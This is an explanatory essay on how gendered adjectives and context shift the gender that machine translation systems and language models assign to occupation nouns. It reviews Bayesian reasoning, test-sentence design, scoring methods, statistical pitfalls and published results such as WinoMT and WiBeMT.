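Suppose an occupation has 100 women and 900 men, and writers use a certain adjective for 6 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men. Writers are then six times as likely to use the adjective for a woman as for a man, but it describes 6 women and 9 men. The adjective raises the chance that the person is a woman from 10 percent to 6 in 15, or 40 percent. The person is still more likely to be a man, so a reader who must pick the likelier gender should keep the masculine form.

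The gender score δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, so it can be added to the logarithm of the starting odds. This gives ln(1/9) + ln 6 = −2.20 + 1.79 = −0.41, which again corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

The cue has to be stronger for some occupations than for others. The table uses a ratio of six throughout and takes the US workforce shares for carpenters and managers from the 2018 studies.

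| Women in the occupation | Chance of a woman after the adjective | Ratio above which a woman is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (carpenters) | 11 percent | 49 |
| 10 percent | 40 percent | 9 |
| 38.5 percent (managers) | 79 percent | 1.6 |
| 50 percent | 86 percent | 1 |

A reader is well calibrated if what they consider 40 percent likely is true 40 percent of the time. A well-calibrated translator who always picks the likelier gender would switch to the feminine for the manager but not for the carpenter. A translator who switches for both gives the adjective too much weight.

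People often get this balance wrong. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* gives the example of a study with 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Jake, one of the 1,000, lives in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. Many people answer that Jake is probably a doctor, but that is right only if the description is more than 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses. Human answers therefore show how readers make these judgments, but they are a poor standard for correct ones. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, add that a similar puzzle about lawyers and engineers has no correct answer under Bayes' rule, because nobody has defined how much the description reveals.

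A corpus ratio supplies the missing number, but it measures what writers mention, which may differ from what women and men are like. Suppose equal shares of male and female doctors are blond, but novelists mention hair color three times as often for women. A mention of blond hair would then triple the odds that a doctor in a novel is a woman, but a hospital visitor could not infer a doctor's gender from blond hair. The ratio from novels is the right one for translating novels, even though it is false as a description of real doctors. It could mislead in a medical record or a job reference.

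The starting share raises the same difficulty. Women make up about 5 percent of the managers mentioned in web news. If the calculation starts from that share, the adjective raises the chance that the manager is a woman to 24 percent instead of 79, so which gender is more likely depends on the source. The calculation also assumes that the ratio is the same within the occupation as in the whole corpus. Writers may use "pretty" much more often for women than for men in general, but the difference may be smaller for surgeons.

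### Once the sentence says "she"

These shares don't matter once an explicit gender word clearly refers to the person. If a sentence calls a doctor "she", adding "grizzled" should not change the translation. Such a cue could reasonably matter only if the reader were unsure whom the pronoun referred to.

People follow stated facts over gender stereotypes when they answer deliberately, but their quick associations still partly follow the stereotype. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, introduced 574 participants to Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants who then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor gave the correct answer on a rating scale. But on an Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words into categories, they still linked Jonathan more strongly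 with "doctor". Their average score was −0.20, where zero is neutral and negative scores favor Jonathan as the doctor. A control group that had learned only where the two went on vacation scored −0.30. When both people in the scenario were men, the quick associations did follow the facts, which suggests that the gender stereotype was the cause. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* reports that people also keep relying on group differences in race, nationality and age when they should set them aside.

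A translation system gives no deliberate answer separate from its translation. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, used OPUS-MT, a freely available translation model, to sample 128 Spanish translations of a sentence in which a mechanic calls to tell someone "that she had completed the repair". Only 43 of the translations made the mechanic a woman. When the sentence used "he" instead, all the translations made the mechanic a man.

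### Follow the likelier gender, or offer both forms

Researchers disagree about what a system should do when a sentence leaves gender open. The argument for choosing the more likely gender is that it produces the fewest mistakes. In the occupation with 10 percent women, 60 of every 100 people described by the adjective are men, so a system that always writes the masculine form makes 40 mistakes. Choosing the feminine form at random 40 percent of the time would produce 48 mistakes on average.

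But all 40 mistakes are about women, because the system translates every woman with that job and description as a man. Cao and Banaji contrast the base rate principle, which favors the statistically likelier answer, with a fairness principle that treats Jonathan and Elizabeth as equally likely to be the doctor. They note that American courts have refused to determine guilt from base rates, and that the European Union has banned insurance premiums that depend on gender.

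Most people don't apply either principle consistently. In *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others*, participants criticized the morals and intellect of someone who made unequal judgments about a man and a woman, and paid money to punish this person. Yet they themselves thought that someone who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor if the person was a man. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics*, participants did not object to the same reasoning about butchers, firefighters or construction workers. They were inferring a job from a gender, whereas a translator infers a gender from a job and a description, but both face the same conflict between accuracy and fairness.

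Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that a well-designed system should ask for clarification or produce several translations, and that it should give the masculine and feminine forms equal probability when the source is ambiguous. This fairness standard differs from calibration, which would allow a system to assign a higher probability to a male mechanic. The researchers hired professional translators to write a masculine and a feminine version of 100 WinoMT sentences, and both versions count as correct when the pronoun is "they". When the mechanic was "they", OPUS-MT produced only masculine nouns in all four target languages.

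One item in the *Translate With Care* (2025) test set introduces Pauline and Atif in Azerbaijani, then uses a pronoun that could refer to either. The neutral reference translation is "One is compassionate and kind", so a system that picks Pauline because of the adjectives does not match it. Spanish and Italian offer fewer neutral wordings, so the alternative in those languages is often to show both forms. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) found that asking systems for alternatives produced more varied and more neutral translations. Showing both forms is practical for a single sentence on a screen, but a printed novel needs a single version, and a passage with five people of unknown gender has 32 possible versions.

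There is more agreement that a single guess should be judged differently from a pattern of guesses. Rescigno and colleagues write that giving an ambiguous person a gender is "not inherently an error" and that the bias lies in the imbalance between masculine and feminine choices. In their English–Italian data, the language model TowerLLM assigned masculine gender to 215 ambiguous people and feminine gender to 35. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for occupations in *Assumed Identities*.

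A masculine default would produce an imbalance this large, but the imbalance doesn't prove that the system's estimates are distorted. A system that judged every case correctly and always wrote the likelier form would turn a 60 to 40 split into 100 to 0. This can't explain the results for the mechanic who was "she", because the masculine form was wrong every time.

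## Building the test sentences and scoring the answers

If a system translates "the mechanic" as a man and "the bubbly mechanic" as a woman, adding "bubbly" caused the change, but not necessarily because the word is associated with women, since any extra word can change a translation. The effect may also depend on the occupation and the pronoun's gender. Testers therefore write a sentence for every combination of adjective, occupation and pronoun gender.

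### The versions of one sentence

The stated gender can be she, he or none. The occupation can lean towards women, towards men or neither way. The adjective can lean towards women, lean towards men, be neutral or be absent. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. The table shows how each version opens for a mechanic, an occupation that leans towards men. It also includes a row in which the adjective describes the other person.

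| Adjective | Opening of the sentence | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| none | The mechanic called the customer because … | baseline |
| neutral | The punctual mechanic called the customer because … | effect of adding any adjective |
| leaning towards women | The bubbly mechanic called the customer because … | effect of the cue |
| leaning towards men | The grizzled mechanic called the customer because … | whether the effect has a direction |
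| leaning towards women, on the other person | The mechanic called the bubbly customer because … | whether the cue leaks |

Each opening has three endings: "she had to cancel the appointment", "he had to cancel the appointment" and "they had to cancel the appointment". Replacing "mechanic" with "hairdresser" and "photographer" covers the other two kinds of occupation. "Punctual" works as a neutral adjective only if its gender score is near the middle of the range for adjectives. It should also be about as common as the gendered adjectives, since a rare word may disrupt a translation more than a common one.

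A tester needs neutral adjectives to separate the effect of a gendered adjective from the effect of adding any adjective at all. Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" only to sentences about women and "handsome" only to sentences about men. Their results show that the adjectives helped, but not whether a neutral one such as "punctual" would have helped as much. Troles and Schmid combined each of their 20 adjectives with each of the 3,168 WinoBias sentences, so every adjective occurs with both pronouns. Feminine translations became more common with both the feminine and the masculine adjectives. The difference between the two lists shows in which direction the gendered adjectives shift translations relative to each other, but without neutral adjectives, we can't tell how much of the overall increase would have occurred with any adjective.

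For the level with no stated gender, Manna and colleagues used "they", which keeps the rest of the sentence almost the same but can refer to both people at once, or to a non-binary person. A sentence with no pronoun, such as "The mechanic called the customer to cancel the appointment", avoids this ambiguity but changes the wording more.

The last row of the table is there because systems often apply one person's gender to everyone in the sentence. WinoMT scores only the person the pronoun refers to, so a system that makes both people women whenever it finds "she" can score well. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, also scored the second person. They gave an English–German system extra training on 388 simple sentences, each with one person and a pronoun. Its accuracy on WinoMT rose from 60.1 to 82.3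 percent, but it also gave the second person the pronoun's gender more often, by 27.4 percentage points. An adjective's effect can spread in the same way. If a system makes a mechanic called "he" a woman because the sentence mentions "the bubbly customer", it has attached the cue to the wrong person and let it override the pronoun.

### Templates or sentences from real text

The mechanic sentence is a template, a fixed frame with slots for the words under test. Templates give the tester full control, but the result can depend on the frame. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Measured bias fell by as much as 81 percent on one task and rose by as much as 162 percent on another. A tester should use many templates and check whether the effect appears in most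 of them.

Some combinations of template and adjective also sound odd. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) used the language model BERT to measure the perplexity of sentences, which is higher for less predictable text. "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8, and "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8. The researchers gave predictable sentences more weight in their analysis. A sentence containing "the rascally accountant" would probably need less weight.

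Taking test sentences from real text avoids odd sentences but gives researchers much less control. For *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) searched Wikipedia and medical research texts for 14 grammatical patterns that link an occupation to a pronoun. Their dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences averaging 30.6 words, compared with 14.3 in WinoMT. But 76 percent of BUG's pronouns are masculine, and stereotypical sentences outnumber anti-stereotypical ones by almost two to one. When annotators checked 1,700 sentences, only 85 percent had the right gender label. In "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right", for example, the pattern wrongly linked "her" to the physician. Levy and colleagues also published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences, but its masculine and feminine sentences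 still differ in content.

A compromise is to edit real sentences by hand. For *MT-GenEval*, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) had annotators write a version of each Wikipedia sentence with the opposite gender, so that a woman scarred by "dour nuns" became a man scarred by "dour monks". They excluded sentences that mention people of different genders. They also excluded sentences with first names, because a system may associate a name with a gender. Annotators can introduce their own stereotypes. One changed "nurse" to "male nurse" in the masculine version, although the instructions prohibited this. A tester could add the four kinds of adjective to such pairs if the original sentence contains no other strong cue.

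### Reading the gender of a translation

To score thousands of translations, a program has to find the occupation noun in each one and work out its gender. In the WinoMT method, a word-alignment program first matches the English words to their counterparts, such as "the doctor" to "la doctora", and a grammatical tagger then identifies the noun's gender, often with the help of its article.

Stanovsky and colleagues checked the program against native speakers on 100 translations for each system and language. Its judgments matched theirs 87 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Some errors occur because the written form doesn't show gender. Hebrew spells the masculine and feminine words for "baker" identically unless the writer adds vowel marks, and the French and Italian article "l'" goes with both genders. An error rate of 13 percent can matter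 when an adjective's effect is only a few points, especially if errors are more common for one gender.

A hand-built list of forms is more accurate. In *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020) listed the usual Czech and Polish translations of each occupation in every grammatical case, and used a tagger only when the list wasn't enough. This method was right for 96.3 percent of a Czech sample and 98.8 percent of a Polish one. The tagger was needed for 284 of the 46,656 Czech translations and was right on only 64.3 percent of them. Troles and Schmid also built a list for German, sorted ambiguous cases by hand, and found no errors among the 2,613 translations they rechecked. However, every new language or occupation needs its own list.

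Currey and colleagues used pairs of reference translations that differ only in gendered words. Their program marks a translation as wrong if it contains any word found only in the reference with the wrong gender. Its agreement with human judgments, measured as an F-score, ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across eight languages. The program can miss errors when the system uses a synonym with the wrong gender that is in neither reference, because it then counts the translation as correct.

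### Reading a preference from a language model's probabilities

A language model that writes English has no occupation noun to inflect, but many models let the tester read the probability of each word. The tester can compare two versions of a sentence that differ only in the pronoun:

R = P(sentence with "she") ÷ P(sentence with "he")

Sentences with one person work best, because in "The bubbly mechanic called the customer because she", the pronoun could refer to the customer.

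R on its own mostly reflects the occupation and the model's general preference for "he". The effect of the adjective is the change in R. Suppose that after "The punctual mechanic closed the shop because", a model gives "she" a probability of 0.10 and "he" 0.40, so R is 0.25 if the rest of the sentence fits both equally well. With "bubbly" in place of "punctual", the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.30, and R is 0.8. The change of adjective has multiplied the odds of "she" by 3.2, but a tester who recorded only the likelier pronoun would have found no effect, because "he" is still more likely.

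Shrestha and colleagues use a similar correction for models like BERT, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. They hide a gender word such as "father" and measure its probability, first with the trait word visible and then with it hidden too. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities shows how much the trait word changed the probability of the gender word.

If the sentence already states a gender, as in "The bubbly mechanic took off his gloves because", the size of the shift in R matters less than whether the model gives "she" a substantial probability as a pronoun for the mechanic.

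### When the program finds no gender

Scoring programs can't assign a gender to every translation. The translation system may have left out the person or turned a hairdresser into a hair salon, or the alignment or tagger may have failed. Kocmi and colleagues describe two ways to handle these cases. Counting them as errors, as WinoMT does, penalizes a translation system for the scoring program's mistakes. Leaving them out means each system is scored on a slightly different set of sentences.

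For Czech, German and Polish the choice hardly mattered, because fewer than 2 percent of the genders were undetected. For Russian about 13 percent were undetected, and every system scored below 50 percent accuracy. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, also warns that undetected genders may have lowered the accuracy of the systems she tested on translating from German. Manna and colleagues found no gender in 9.4 to 12.8 percent of their Italian translations, and the rate was highest for the most accurate of their three models.

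Undetected genders do the most damage when they are more common with one kind of adjective. In Troles and Schmid's data, Microsoft Translator produced 1,287 unclassifiable translations with feminine adjectives and 6,057 with masculine ones, out of 31,680 each. The published counts give these accuracies:

| Microsoft Translator, English to German | Feminine adjectives | Masculine adjectives |
|---|---|---|
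| Accuracy, unclassifiable and neutral translations counted as errors | 79.4% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy, unclassifiable and neutral translations left out | 84.0% | 82.7% |

Changing the scoring rule nearly eliminates a 13-point difference. Excluding the translations that can't be classified can also mislead. With masculine adjectives, 39.3 percent of the classified translations were feminine, but the figure for all translations could be anywhere from 32 percent, if all the unclassifiable ones were masculine, to 51 percent, if they were all feminine. For feminine adjectives, the range is 41 to 45 percent, so the excluded translations could change which list of adjectives produces more feminine translations.

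*Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (2021) adds that a higher rate of inconclusive results for one gender is itself evidence of an imbalance. Testers should therefore report how many translations had no detected gender for each combination of pronoun, occupation and adjective, and read a sample of them by hand.

### Four measures and two invented systems

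Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the person has the correct gender. It applies only to unambiguous sentences.

ΔG is the gap between masculine and feminine performance, measured as the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. For each gender,

F1 = 2 × correct translations ÷ (sentences with that gender + translations with that gender)

F1 for men therefore drops if a system changes men to women or women to men. A positive ΔG means the system does better on men.

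ΔS is accuracy on stereotypical sentences minus accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues describe it as a difference in F1, but Kappl found that their published code uses accuracy.

The feminine share is the number of feminine translations divided by all translations that are clearly feminine or masculine. It needs no correct answer, so it also works for ambiguous sentences.

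Suppose two systems each translate 400 sentences, 100 of each kind, and the program detects a gender every time. The table shows how many translations are correct.

| Occupation and pronoun | Kind of sentence | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic, he | stereotypical | 95 | 95 |
| mechanic, she | anti-stereotypical | 45 | 45 |
| hairdresser, he | anti-stereotypical | 95 | 45 |
| hairdresser, she | stereotypical | 45 | 95 |
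| **Accuracy** | | 70% | 70% |
| **ΔG** | | 16 points | 0 |
| **ΔS** | | 0 | 50 points |
| **Feminine share** | | 25% | 50% |

System A gets the gender of 190 of the 200 men right but translates 110 of the 200 women as men, so it produces 300 masculine translations and 100 feminine ones. Its F1 is 2 × 190 ÷ (200 + 300) = 0.76 for men and 2 × 90 ÷ (200 + 100) = 0.60 for women, so ΔG is 0.16, or 16 points. System B gets 140 people of each gender right, so both F1 scores are 0.70 and ΔG is 0. But it gets 190 of the 200 stereotypical sentences right (95%) and only 90 of the 200 anti-stereotypical ones (45%), so ΔS is 50 points.

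System A has a masculine default and System B follows stereotypes, yet they have the same accuracy, and each gets a perfect zero on one of the two gap measures. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) warn that a system that translates nearly everyone as a man will have a very low ΔS, because it is right about half the time on both kinds of sentence. One of the Polish systems that Kocmi and colleagues tested had a ΔS of only 4.3 but a ΔG of 50.3. Saunders and Byrne therefore also report the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which is 3 for System A and 1 for System B.

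These numbers measure an adjective's effect only if the tester calculates them separately for each kind of adjective and each pronoun. If "bubbly" makes a system translate ten more people in every hundred as women, whether the pronoun is "she" or "he", the system gets ten more women right and ten more men wrong. Overall accuracy stays the same, although the adjective has changed a tenth of the translations. Even separate figures don't show whether the system used the pronoun in a particular sentence, so Manna and colleagues also report minimal pair accuracy, the share of he/she pairs in which the system gets both genders right.

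### Testing sentences that share words

Troles and Schmid used chi-squared tests, which treat every sentence as an independent observation. But their 31,680 sentences with feminine adjectives contain only ten different adjectives. If "blonde" has an unusually strong effect, it raises the feminine share across 3,168 sentences, which the test counts as 3,168 separate pieces of evidence.

A standard formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, shows how much this matters:

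design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of sentences that share a word, and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of sentences by the design effect gives the number of independent sentences that would provide as much information. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the design effect for ten adjectives in 3,168 sentences each is about 33. The 31,680 sentences therefore provide about as much information as 970 independent ones, and the true margin of error is almost six times as wide as it would be if all the sentences were independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

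Using the same sentences with feminine and neutral adjectives can be an advantage if the tester calculates the difference within each sentence and then averages the differences. Miller recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions because it removes the variation between easy and hard questions. Pairing the sentences doesn't solve the problem of shared adjectives, since no adjective is on both lists.

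A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of sharing. It estimates the average effect of each factor while allowing individual templates and words to differ from the average. Shrestha and colleagues used such a model with gender as the factor and with separate adjustments for templates and trait words. For the crossed design, the model would be:

feminine translation ~ pronoun × occupation type × adjective type + (1 | template) + (1 | occupation) + (1 | adjective)

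The multiplication signs let the effect of an adjective depend on the pronoun and the occupation, so the model can show whether "bubbly" still matters when the sentence contains "he". The terms in brackets give each template, occupation and adjective its own starting level. Because a translation is either feminine or not, the model should be logistic, which means it predicts the odds of a feminine form. If the effect of the adjectives varies between templates, the model should allow for that too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the usual paired tests are special cases of models like this.

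No statistical model can make up for a very short word list. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that allow for clustering, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual confidence intervals fail on small test sets even with that correction. With ten adjectives on each side, a simple alternative is to calculate one feminine share per adjective and compare the 20 numbers. The tester then divides the 20 adjectives into two groups of ten in all 184,756 possible ways and checks how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one.

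Adding adjectives helps more than adding sentences per adjective. With the same correlation of 0.01, ten adjectives in 2,000 sentences each are equivalent to about 950 independent sentences, while 40 adjectives in 500 sentences each are equivalent to about 3,300.

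## What adding an adjective does to a translation

An adjective such as "pretty" can change the gender of a translated occupation noun even when a pronoun already shows the person's gender. Three experiments published between 2019 and 2022 measured how often this happens. Adjectives associated with men also made feminine translations more common, which is the opposite of what the stereotype would predict.

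### "Pretty" for women and "handsome" for men

The paper that introduced WinoMT briefly reports the earliest of these experiments. Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before each person referred to by a feminine pronoun and "handsome" before each person referred to by a masculine one. For example, "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" became "The pretty doctor asked the nurse to help her". They translated the new sentences with Google Translate and counted how often the translation gave the person the right gender.

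| Google Translate, 2019 | Accuracy without adjectives | Accuracy with adjectives | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 63.5% | +10.4 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 48.9% | +11.2 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 42.9% | +4.5 |

In Spanish, the gain is about 400 of the 3,888 sentences. In one of them, Google Translate translated the baker as the masculine "el panadero" without an adjective, but as "la panadera bonita" with "pretty". Both English versions contained "she", which already indicated the baker's gender without the adjective.

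Stanovsky and colleagues call this "fighting bias with bias". In their account, "doctor" pulls the translation towards the masculine, "pretty" pulls it towards the feminine, and the two partly cancel out. They took the improvement as a further sign of gender bias and did not recommend adding adjectives as a remedy. Choosing the right adjective requires knowing which person the pronoun refers to, and a program that knew this could correct the gender directly.

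That reading may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The test never paired "pretty" with men or "handsome" with women, so any adjective might have helped as much. The published figures also combine sentences about women and men, so "handsome" may not have helped at all. The paper covers eight languages but reports adjective results for only three, after stating that performance improved "in some languages".

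Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested ordinary adjectives in Google Translate. They translated Hungarian sentences such as "ő egy jó orvos" ("he/she is a good doctor") and varied the adjective between "good", "very good", "bad" and "very bad". The occupation affected the choice of pronoun more than the adjective did. Because "ő" can mean "he" or "she", either translation was correct, and the sentences stated no gender for the adjective to override.

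### Both kinds of adjective with both pronouns

Troles and Schmid supplied the missing combinations in WiBeMT by also pairing "bubbly" with men and "grizzled" with women. In July 2020 they translated its sentences and the original WinoBias sentences into German with DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate.

They expected masculine adjectives to produce more masculine translations. The opposite happened in all three systems. DeepL's counts show how the feminine share moved. Without an adjective, DeepL produced 1,259 feminine translations among 3,017 with a clear gender, or 41.7 percent. With feminine adjectives the figure was 15,092 of 30,478, or 49.5 percent. With masculine adjectives it was 13,525 of 30,328, or 44.6 percent, which is lower than with feminine adjectives but still higher than with none. (The paper's text attributes this last set of percentages to "a feminine adjective",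 but its table shows that they belong to the masculine ones.)

The same counts give the accuracy for each pronoun:

| English to German, July 2020 | No adjective | Feminine adjectives | Masculine adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepL**, feminine share | 41.7% | 49.5% | 44.6% |
| "she" sentences correct | 78.2% | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| "he" sentences correct | 93.7% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| **Microsoft**, feminine share | 35.8% | 42.5% | 39.3% |
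| "she" sentences correct | 64.6% | 76.9% | 72.5% |
| "he" sentences correct | 91.6% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| **Google**, feminine share | 33.2% | 40.1% | 37.9% |
| "she" sentences correct | 55.5% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| "he" sentences correct | 88.9% | 87.9% | 89.3% |

In Troles and Schmid's table, feminine adjectives improved the "she" sentences by 11 to 13 points and worsened the "he" sentences by 1 to 5. Masculine adjectives improved the "she" sentences by 6 to 10 points and changed the "he" sentences by less than one point in either direction. Troles and Schmid write that "any adjective" has the first effect, with a gain of 12 to 13 points for "she", but their table shows it only for feminine adjectives.

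The clearest evidence in WiBeMT that an adjective can outweigh a pronoun comes from DeepL's translations of "he" sentences. DeepL translated the men in these sentences as women 6.3 percent of the time without an adjective and 11.2 percent of the time with a feminine one. With a masculine adjective, the rate was 6.7 percent, so the increase depended on the adjective's gender. For Microsoft and Google, feminine adjectives worsened the results on "he" sentences by only about one percentage point.

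These counts also make it possible to rebuild the 2019 experiment, in which "pretty" and "handsome" always agreed with the pronoun, and to add the disagreeing cases it lacked. The middle column below uses only sentences in which the adjective agrees with the pronoun, and the last column uses only those in which it disagrees.

| Overall accuracy | No adjective | Adjective matches the pronoun | Adjective contradicts the pronoun |
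|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 86.0% | 91.5% | 86.4% |
| Microsoft | 78.4% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Google | 72.3% | 78.7% | 77.6% |

Google Translate, the system that Stanovsky and colleagues had used, gained 6.4 points from matching adjectives and 5.4 from contradictory ones, so most of the improvement had little to do with whether the adjective suited the pronoun. Troles and Schmid suspected this, writing that the earlier team could probably have added either "handsome" or "pretty" to every sentence and still seen accuracy rise. That isn't true of DeepL, which gained 5.4 points from matching adjectives but only 0.4 from contradictory ones. The target language differs from those tested in 2019, and Google may have changed its system between the two studies, so the table can't show how much of the Spanish gain came from the word "pretty" itself.

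### How much the unusable translations matter

These percentages exclude unusable translations, in which the occupation noun had no clear gender. Masculine adjectives produced far more of them than feminine adjectives in Microsoft's system (6,057 against 1,287) and Google's (4,398 against 1,300). DeepL's numbers were lower and closer together, at 869 and 652. The paper does not explain the difference. Rare words such as "rascally" and "debonair" may have made some translations unusable, but the paper gives no results for individual adjectives.

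Counting all the unusable translations first as masculine and then as feminine shows which conclusions survive.

| Possible range of the feminine share | No adjective | Feminine adjectives | Masculine adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 40.7–43.2% | 48.5–50.6% | 43.4–46.1% |
| Microsoft | 33.7–39.6% | 40.8–44.9% | 31.7–51.0% |
| Google | 31.3–36.9% | 38.5–42.6% | 32.6–46.7% |

Feminine adjectives raised the feminine share in all three systems, whatever gender the unusable translations would have had. Surprisingly, masculine adjectives appeared to raise it too, but this result is secure only for DeepL, by a margin of 0.2 points. For Microsoft and Google, masculine adjectives might have raised the share, lowered it, or raised it more than feminine ones did, depending on the unusable translations.

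Counting the unusable and neutral translations as errors also shrinks the gains from contradictory adjectives. Google's gain falls from 5.4 points to 2.5, and Microsoft's disappears. This scoring is harsh, since a neutral German word such as "Reinigungskraft" for a cleaner is not a mistake, but it shows that Microsoft's gain depends on how these translations are scored.

The small number of adjectives is another reason for caution, although Troles and Schmid found the difference between the two lists significant in every system. If individual adjectives typically differed from their list's average by 5 points, the difference between two lists of ten adjectives would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. DeepL's difference of 4.9 points would just exceed that margin, while Microsoft's 3.2 and Google's 2.2 would not.

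### Matching and mismatching adjectives in twenty languages

WinoBias sentences mention two people, so a system that gets the gender wrong may have relied on a gender association or linked the pronoun to the wrong person. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2022) rules out the second explanation by using sentences with one person and an explicitly gendered word that can only refer to that person, such as "My nurse is a good father". A grammar of 82 rules generated up to 1.8 million sentences, and four openly available models translated them from English into as many as 20 languages. The models were OPUS-MT, mBART-50 and two sizes of M2M-100, which translates directly between many languages.

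Even with only one person in each sentence, the best model, the larger M2M-100, got the gender right in only 74 percent of the Portuguese sentences, 63 percent of the Spanish ones and 44 percent of the Urdu ones. Some of the shortfall comes from translations whose gender the scoring program could not determine, which were 17 percent of the Spanish translations but only 1 percent of the German ones. In German, the model's accuracy fell by 13 points when a man had an occupation associated with women, and by 31 points when a woman had one associated with men.

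The adjectives came from psychologists' lists of gender stereotypes, not from corpus counts. "The nanny is my sexy sister" was translated correctly more often than "The nanny is my logical sister", and "The sheriff is my logical brother" more often than "The sheriff is my feminine brother". When a man had an occupation associated with men, the adjective's gender made no consistent difference, probably because the gender word, the occupation and the masculine default all favored a masculine translation. The adjectives mattered more when the person was a woman or the occupation was associated with women.

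"Feminine" and "masculine" are poor examples of statistical cues because they come close to stating a gender, and they produced some of the lowest accuracies when they contradicted the gender word. But the pattern also appears with other adjectives. "Graceful" and "delicate" improved accuracy for women more than "logical" did. There are exceptions, such as "emotional", which was among the adjectives with the highest accuracy for men even though the lists count it as feminine.

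Moving the adjective from beside the occupation ("that handsome nurse is my brother") to beside the gender word ("that nurse is my handsome brother") made little difference. If the adjective worked only by forming a familiar phrase with the noun it describes, this move should have weakened its influence on the translation of "nurse". But the adjective describes the same person in both positions, so this test can't show whether "bubbly" would affect the translation of "mechanic" if it described the customer.

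Renduchintala and Williams compared matching adjectives with mismatching ones, but not with sentences without an adjective. Their experiment therefore confirms in many more languages that the adjective's gender matters, which WiBeMT showed most clearly for DeepL, but it can't confirm that adding any adjective makes feminine translations more common.

They also tried to remove the influence of the occupation by inventing 22 occupations. A simple program produced words such as "nurson", "plumbervist" and "farper" by imitating the letter sequences of real occupations. The invented words led to more translations without a clear gender, but the larger M2M-100 still got the gender right more often for men than for women. A masculine default explains this gap, since the model can't have learned stereotypes about invented occupations. Still, the words carried some associations. "Nurson" had the highest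 accuracy of all 22 for women and the lowest for men, presumably because it begins like "nurse".

### Extra text that says nothing about the person's gender

Studies of extra sentences do not support the idea that adding an adjective could help, regardless of its gender, simply by giving the system more text to work with. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) trained one model to translate Basque sentences into Spanish one at a time and another to read the preceding Basque sentence as well. They tested both on parliamentary text in which neither Basque sentence revealed the gender the Spanish needed. For each item, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the correct Spanish translation or to the same translation with the other gender.

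| Basque to Spanish, parliamentary text | Masculine items correct | Feminine items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 90% | 10% |
| With the preceding sentence | 98% | 2% |
| With a sentence from a TED talk instead | 88% | 12% |

Total accuracy stayed at 50 percent throughout, as expected when the source doesn't indicate gender. But adding the preceding sentence made the model choose the masculine almost every time. Gete and Etchegoyhen suspected that the sentence revealed the topic, since parliamentary text in the training data strongly favors masculine forms. The TED talk results support this explanation, because preceding sentences on other topics barely changed the balance between masculine and feminine. The model thus used the extra sentence as a statistical cue about the kind of text, even though it contained no information about the person.

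When the extra sentence states the person's gender, translation accuracy improves, and it improves more if the occupation is associated with that gender. In the same paper's English to German test, giving the system such a sentence raised accuracy for women from 17 to 56 percent in occupations associated with women, and from 18 to 40 percent in occupations associated with men.

Extra text can also favor the feminine. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five open language models choose between masculine and feminine pronouns in English sentences. In one sentence, a mechanic called to tell the customer that "he" or "she" had completed the repair. They put another sentence about the same two people before it, with a pronoun that gave the customer's gender, as in "her car would be ready in the morning". The customer's gender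 is no evidence of the mechanic's, but all five models tended to choose the same gender for the mechanic, and a feminine pronoun changed their answers more than a masculine one. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had a smaller effect.

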